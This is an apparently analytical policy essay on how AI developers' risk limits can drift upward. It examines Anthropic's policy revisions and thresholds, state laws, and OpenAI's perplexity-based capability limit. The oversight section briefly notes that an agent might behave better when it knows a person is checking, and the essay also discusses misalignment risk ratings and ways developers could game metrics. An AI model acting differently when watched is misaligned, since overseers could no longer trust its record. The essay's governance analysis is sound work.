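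In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the AI governance institute GovAI stress that the company did not lower any existing safeguard, but they find that it lowered the starting point for future ones. The old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if rivals had none like them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

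They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's policy sets no requirement that a model must meet before release. Anthropic judges its own safety argument, and he thinks a company can always convince itself that the argument is strong if the release matters enough.

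Anthropic announced and explained the change in Version 3.0, so it was not drift in the strict sense. But the company chose a new procedure without stating how much risk it would now accept. Williams and Freund trace how the exception for rivals had also widened in steps. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it covered any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 the reasoning behind the exception had become a basis for the whole policy. Anthropic justified each step by what rivals might do, so this history is better evidence that baselines move than that limits rise because AI becomes more useful.

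### Reworded thresholds

Anthropic has also changed the thresholds that trigger its safeguards. In February 2026, its threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make a chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon only has to be capable of causing damage comparable to COVID-19's.

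The new wording therefore requires more ability from the model but less harm from the weapon. A model that sped up work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, without replacing the specialist, could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would cross only the new one.

Anthropic said the new threshold better tracks the threat it is concerned about. That may be right, since a shortage of experts could well be the main obstacle to making such weapons. But in August, according to The Next Web, the company reported that its models might significantly help the relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the models would have crossed the old one, because it also required a more destructive weapon.

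Crossing either threshold would have required little new from Anthropic. It plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise governments on detecting and responding to the threat. The policy's stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry.

In July, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI was making that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved because other improvements had run out, but AI kept it steady, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, which it admits has been difficult to define.

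### A higher estimate or a higher limit

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". This changed its estimate of the risk, but not necessarily its limit on how much risk is acceptable.

The rating had been "very low" for some time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had given the models of summer 2025 a similar rating. Anthropic raised the rating as a precaution after becoming less certain, and The Next Web reports that senior staff argued on both sides. We would expect the opposite from a company whose estimates always favoured release.

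The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also rose to "low", in this case because the February report had overlooked the contractors who were using models without filters. Anthropic now judges that this risk was already "low" in February, so the company had been running more risk than it realised. Nobody had chosen to accept the extra risk, so this is closer to the unnoticed movement Rasmussen describes than to a deliberate change of limit.

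It is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's limit also rose. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly in response to the new ratings. That implies only that it will continue when it rates the risk as "low", which may have been true all along. If Anthropic had written in February that it would stop at "low", the August report would have tested whether the company would keep to that limit.

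### Evidence against a one-way climb

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, Zinner reported. This is the clearest case of Anthropic declining to use its flexibility, because it could have waited until it observed the acceleration in its current models but instead relied on the acceleration it expected. At the end of the month, Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models.

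But crossing that threshold had become much less demanding for Anthropic. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed protection against theft by states, which Karnofsky considered out of reach without something like a pause. The current policy requires ambitious security research, fuller records of AI development and several other measures. The statement to investors and the higher rating in August both fit his argument that companies report danger more honestly when doing so burdens them less. The lighter requirements also mean that the threshold restrains the company less.

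Older industries provide stronger evidence against upward drift. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that the risk of death in commercial aviation fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, while flying became far more common. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. If people always tolerated more risk as benefits grew, both rates should have risen.

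Growing wealth helps explain the fall, because richer people will pay more for safety. The proportional rule divides an agent's benefit by the value of preventing a fatality, and that value rises with income. Suppose the renewal agent's benefit doubles to $160 million while incomes also double, raising the value of preventing a fatality from $10 million to $20 million. The limit stays at eight deaths a year. In Jones's model, the value of life rises faster than consumption, so the limit would fall.

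But an agent's benefit can grow much faster than incomes. If the benefit doubles in a year while incomes and the value of preventing a fatality grow by 2%, the limit rises from eight deaths to almost 16.

Aviation also has protections that AI agents mostly lack. Its ceiling on catastrophic failures doesn't rise with an airline's profits, and independent investigators study major crashes, which are almost impossible to hide. So its record is good evidence that an industry can avoid drift, but weak evidence that an industry with a limit tied to benefit could. Even in aviation, it can be dangerous to let the company that benefits estimate the risk. American regulators delegated much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

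## Rules that could keep the limit from drifting

Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures stayed the same while Boeing assessed the 737 MAX, but the assessment was wrong. Most rules against drift likewise prevent one cause of it but not others.

| Rule | Drift it can stop | Drift it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling set by an outside body, whatever the benefit | Growing benefits and dependence raise the limit | Developers underestimate the risk |
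| One risk budget for all developers | Many small additions create a large total | Developers underestimate the risk |
| A baseline frozen at a date | Rivals' riskier models raise the baseline | Other terms of the comparison change |
| Loosening made harder than tightening | Repeated revisions add up | Developers present loosening as clarification |
| Oversight relaxed by record | Developers cite benefits to win looser oversight | An uneventful run breeds overconfidence |
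| Safeguard spending tied to gains | Growing profits make safeguards look unaffordable | The money goes on safeguards that don't work |

### A ceiling that someone else sets

In the earlier example, a regulator let the yearly chance of catastrophe start at 0.1% and double each year with the benefit, which made a catastrophe within six years about 6.2% likely. A ceiling of 0.2% would stop the limit from rising after the second year and reduce the six-year chance to about 1.1%.

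But the ceiling blocks more benefits as agents improve. If it blocks $1 billion in benefits in the first year and that amount doubles every year, it blocks $32 billion in the sixth. The pressure to lift the ceiling grows at the same rate, so it matters who has the authority to lift it.

A developer can weaken its own risk limit by weakening the team that applies it, even if the written limit stays the same. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds. Shortly before, the company had said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a campaign group. Other OpenAI staff may have taken over the assessments, but if an outside body were in charge of the limit, the public would not have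 to guess whether that work had continued.

If the ceiling covered only released agents, developers could still avoid it by running their riskiest agents internally. OpenAI was running the agent in the Medicare breach that way, so the ceiling would have to cover internal use too. Developers could also underestimate the risk. Campos and colleagues want each developer to have an audit team that is isolated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. That would help correct estimates that are honest but too optimistic, though an auditor on the company's payroll is less independent than a regulator.

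### One budget for every developer

Suppose 20 developers each keep their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 500. A regulator could instead fix the total at 1 in 10,000 and divide it equally, which would leave each developer 1 in 200,000. If another 20 developers entered the market, each share would fall to 1 in 400,000. Campos and colleagues likewise define risk tolerance as the total level of risk that society will accept from AI systems.

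A risk budget can also take benefits into account without letting them raise the total risk allowed. American power stations have traded permits to emit sulphur dioxide since the 1990s, and AI developers could trade shares of risk in the same way. The developer of a very useful agent could then buy shares from the developer of a less useful one. However, developers would bid according to the revenue they expect, which is an unreliable guide to how much everyone else would benefit.

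Nobody can measure an annual risk of 1 in 200,000 the way power station operators measure emissions, because confirming it from experience would take about 600,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Anthropic's range for a catastrophe from a novel weapon is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, or roughly 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per year. If all of that counted against Anthropic, the low figure would use up its entire share, and the high figure would be 20 times the budget for the whole industry.

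Joint risks are hard to divide. In the earlier example, ten models could each help the same terrorist group, creating a 5% chance of an attack, so a regulator might attribute 0.5% to each developer. If one developer withdrew and the regulator let someone else use its 0.5%, the actual total risk would rise, because the other nine models would still create the full 5%.

Equal shares would also reward developers for splitting up. If one of the 20 split into five companies, each of the resulting 24 developers would get a share of 1 in 240,000. The five companies would together hold 1 in 48,000, more than four times the original developer's share. The regulator could prevent this by treating companies with the same owner as one, but developers abroad would remain outside the budget.

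### A baseline frozen at a date

If two developers may each release an agent 10% riskier than the other's latest, the permitted risk rises almost tenfold in 24 releases. If both must instead use the agents of one fixed year as their baseline, neither can ever exceed that year's risk by more than 10%. Anthropic's policy uses a fixed baseline of this kind for novel weapons, set at 2023.

The policy contains another partly fixed baseline. To decide whether AI is dramatically speeding up AI research, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the fastest it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the work. The threshold is double that pace, or two years' progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, the threshold would be an 81-fold gain, however fast rivals were moving. The pace must also be double what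 Anthropic would now expect without AI's help, which it has to estimate.

A frozen baseline becomes less realistic every year. By 2030, an attacker whom one developer turns away may get the same help from a free model. The developer's model would still count as dangerous when compared with 2023, so the developer would have to pay for safeguards that stopped few attacks. Developers would have to accept that cost if regulators wanted to limit the total danger. Testing would also get harder, because testers would have to keep the 2023 models running and find people who could still work without newer ones.

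Frozen baselines can also be too lenient. In the renewal example, doctors and pharmacists cause ten deaths a year. If better software cut that to five by 2030, a baseline from 2026 would still allow an agent that caused nine. Regulators could avoid this by using the old figure or the current one, whichever is lower.

Even if the baseline date is fixed, other parts of the comparison can change. Anthropic kept 2023 as its baseline year when it reworded its threshold for novel weapons.

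### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

A company or regulator could let officials tighten a limit immediately but require them to give notice, publish their evidence and obtain outside approval before loosening it.

Anthropic's policy uses the same procedure for loosening its rules as for tightening them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. It put five versions into effect from 24 February to 8 July 2026. The Trust must explicitly approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, but Anthropic only has to consult the Trust before changing that requirement.

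Anthropic applies a mild one-way rule to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for improving its safeguards. The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it. It also hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the results were safe.

Outside approval is only useful if the approver sees the evidence. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, METR had seen that evidence and had the right to say whether the findings depended on it. An approver could work on those terms, though the public would have to trust it. Amodei wants federal law to provide for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The approver also needs to be independent. Under Anthropic's policy, review organisations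 can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on AI developers for their revenue.

Rules that make a limit easier to tighten than to loosen can sometimes leave it looser. Suppose a regulator has weak evidence that agents should not make payments. She risks little by trying a ban that she can lift next month. But if lifting it would take a year, developers will fight it harder and she may wait for stronger evidence, so the limit could end up looser than if tightening and loosening were equally easy. Emergency restrictions that lapse after six months unless she confirms them would reduce this problem.

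Developers could also call a loosening a clarification, or combine it with a tightening. A simple test would count a change as a loosening if any model covered by the old rule could fall outside the new one. Anthropic's rewording of its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 would count as a loosening under this test, even though it also tightened the threshold by lowering the amount of destruction required.

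### Oversight relaxed by record

Utah is relaxing its oversight of a medical AI in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI began issuing new acne prescriptions on 5 October without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The company can't skip a stage by showing that its AI saves patients time or money.

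If the physician found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If there were still none after 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. That rate is probably low enough for acne, since the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It would be too high for blood thinners, where a wrong dose can kill. The short list may therefore protect patients more than the physician's checks do.

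Weekly samples can miss a new fault for some time. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and the physician checks 20 of them. A fault that affects one prescription in 200 would turn up in the sample about once every ten weeks, after affecting about 50 patients.

NASA also became less cautious after a run of flights without disaster, so regulators should reward an agent's clean record only if someone was checking for errors throughout. They would have to specify how many errors would send an agent back a stage, and restart the count when the model changes. A new tool might also justify a restart because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and the systems it interacts with.

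A developer could build a good record on easy cases, then move the agent to harder ones. An agent might also behave better when it knows a person is checking everything. Random checks would give a more accurate record than an early stage of full review. But no record that is practical to collect could justify relaxing safeguards against a disaster expected once in 10,000 years.

New agents incur the full cost of supervision however safe they are, and a large company will get through the early stages faster than a small one. These drawbacks seem acceptable for frequent errors that people can notice and correct.

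### Spending part of the gains on safeguards

In the earlier ALARP example, having a person approve each payment cost 5% of an agent's profit, and the developer could refuse to do it once profit reached $1 billion. Suppose the developer instead had to spend 5% of any growth in profit on safeguards. If profit grew from $100 million to $1 billion, the developer would have to spend another $45 million. Added to the $5 million it already spent, that would cover the approvals, which would now cost $50 million.

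Whether the extra spending lowers the risk depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose profit doubles because the agent does twice as much work, and expected harm rises from $10 million to $20 million. If the new safeguards prevent three-quarters of that harm, expected harm falls to $5 million. If they prevent only a quarter, expected harm is $15 million, and other people face more risk than before even though the developer has done its duty.

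Regulators could avoid this by setting results that safeguards must achieve. Campos and colleagues propose a standard for each level of danger. For example, once an agent could empty a bank account unaided, its monitor might have to stop 99.9% of unauthorised transfers in tests, whatever the cost.

A spending duty would also fall on the wrong developers. The developer of a profitable spreadsheet agent would have to spend millions addressing harms that hardly exist, while the developer of a dangerous agent that lost money would owe nothing.

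The easiest way to evade a rule on safeguard spending would be to relabel other spending as safeguards. Training an agent to follow instructions more closely helps both safety and sales, so a developer could count all of it as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. A regulator would need such data from every developer and would need to set its own definition of a safeguard.

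### What state laws now require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI: California and New York (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*), and Illinois (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

| Law | In force from | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
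| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

None of them sets a maximum level of risk or specifies how benefits should count. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It doesn't limit how likely such an incident can be, so each developer sets that limit in its own framework. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

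SB 53 contains weak versions of two of the rules above. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it has to disclose a loosening, though it needs nobody's approval. The law also excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can't use this exception by pointing to information that a rival's model already provides.

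The audits in Illinois could check developers that assess their own risks. But if auditors judge a developer against its own framework, it could pass by making weak commitments and keeping them. The penalties are also small for such large companies. New York's law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

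### OpenAI's proposal for limits that move

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

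The stated reasons for loosening this limit don't include benefit, so it doesn't scale with benefit. But AI itself could raise the limit. Suppose AI is allowed to be at most twice as capable as people. If "people" includes people using AI tools, and those tools double what people can do, the limit doubles too.

The proposed limit could hold a developer back for years, because the developer could pass it only by proving its safeguards adequate. Downes (2026) therefore goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future* by calling the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But somebody has to judge the proof, and Constantin notes that the proposal leaves open who would check compliance, what would happen to a developer that broke the rules, and where the first limit should be. If each developer judged its own safeguards, there would in practice be no limit, as Downes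 claims.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance each time, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. In general, if the model gives the correct words probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *pᵢ*. Developers often report that average, called the loss.

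Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing his own company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that the measure is easy to game, misses much of what makes models capable, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn tasks such as writing code by trial and error. Perplexity doesn't reflect this training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of what the measure misses. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

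To game such a limit, a developer would make its model look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler trick. If a model with a perplexity of 10 learned to give the correct word a one-in-a-billion chance 1% of the time, its perplexity would rise to 12, even though its other predictions would be as good as before.

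Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think a number is harder to game than a written safety argument, and that developers could improve the standard once it existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed combining it with other measures.

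Larsen and colleagues worry more about what would happen when the limit loosened. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while it was in force, and a developer could use them all at once when it ended. After a year's pause, most of the delayed progress could then arrive suddenly, before anyone had tested safeguards at the levels in between. Regulators could reduce that danger by lifting the limit gradually, or by also restricting research into better training methods.

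### When a frozen number becomes wrong

Limits on AI often rely on a stand-in for danger, such as the computing power used in training, and stand-ins go out of date. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with 1/81 of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that models trained with the same amount of computing power may differ greatly in ability, because some training techniques use it more efficiently than others.

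Updating the stand-in can also go wrong. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most planned laws assumed better models would come from bigger training runs, just as evidence was growing that this approach might be "hitting a wall". Developers were turning instead to models that reason for longer when answering. But by late 2026, OpenAI's figures showed that the first stage of training had been improving much faster over the past year or so. A government that stopped monitoring that stage in 2025 would have missed the change.

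The limit could also sensibly apply to either total deaths or the death rate, but the regulator should choose between them before the agent grows. The net-benefit test would allow the renewal agent to cause eight deaths a year among a million patients. If the regulator froze that total and the agent grew to serve ten million, the agent would have to become ten times safer per patient to stay within the limit. Freezing the rate at eight per million would let total deaths rise to 80 a year.

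Campos and colleagues separate the risk that society tolerates from the measurements that developers use to stay below it. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If trials provided good evidence that models scoring 60% on a test gave attackers no real help, she could raise the score that triggers extra safeguards from 60% to 80% without asking the public to accept a higher chance of catastrophe.

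Sometimes the tolerated risk itself should change. It should fall if safer ways of doing the same work appear. In a pandemic, a government might reasonably accept more risk from an agent that could speed up a vaccine, much as HSE lets emergency crews exceed its ceiling to save lives. The government could publish the higher limit with an end date, after which the old limit would return automatically unless somebody made the case for the higher one again.
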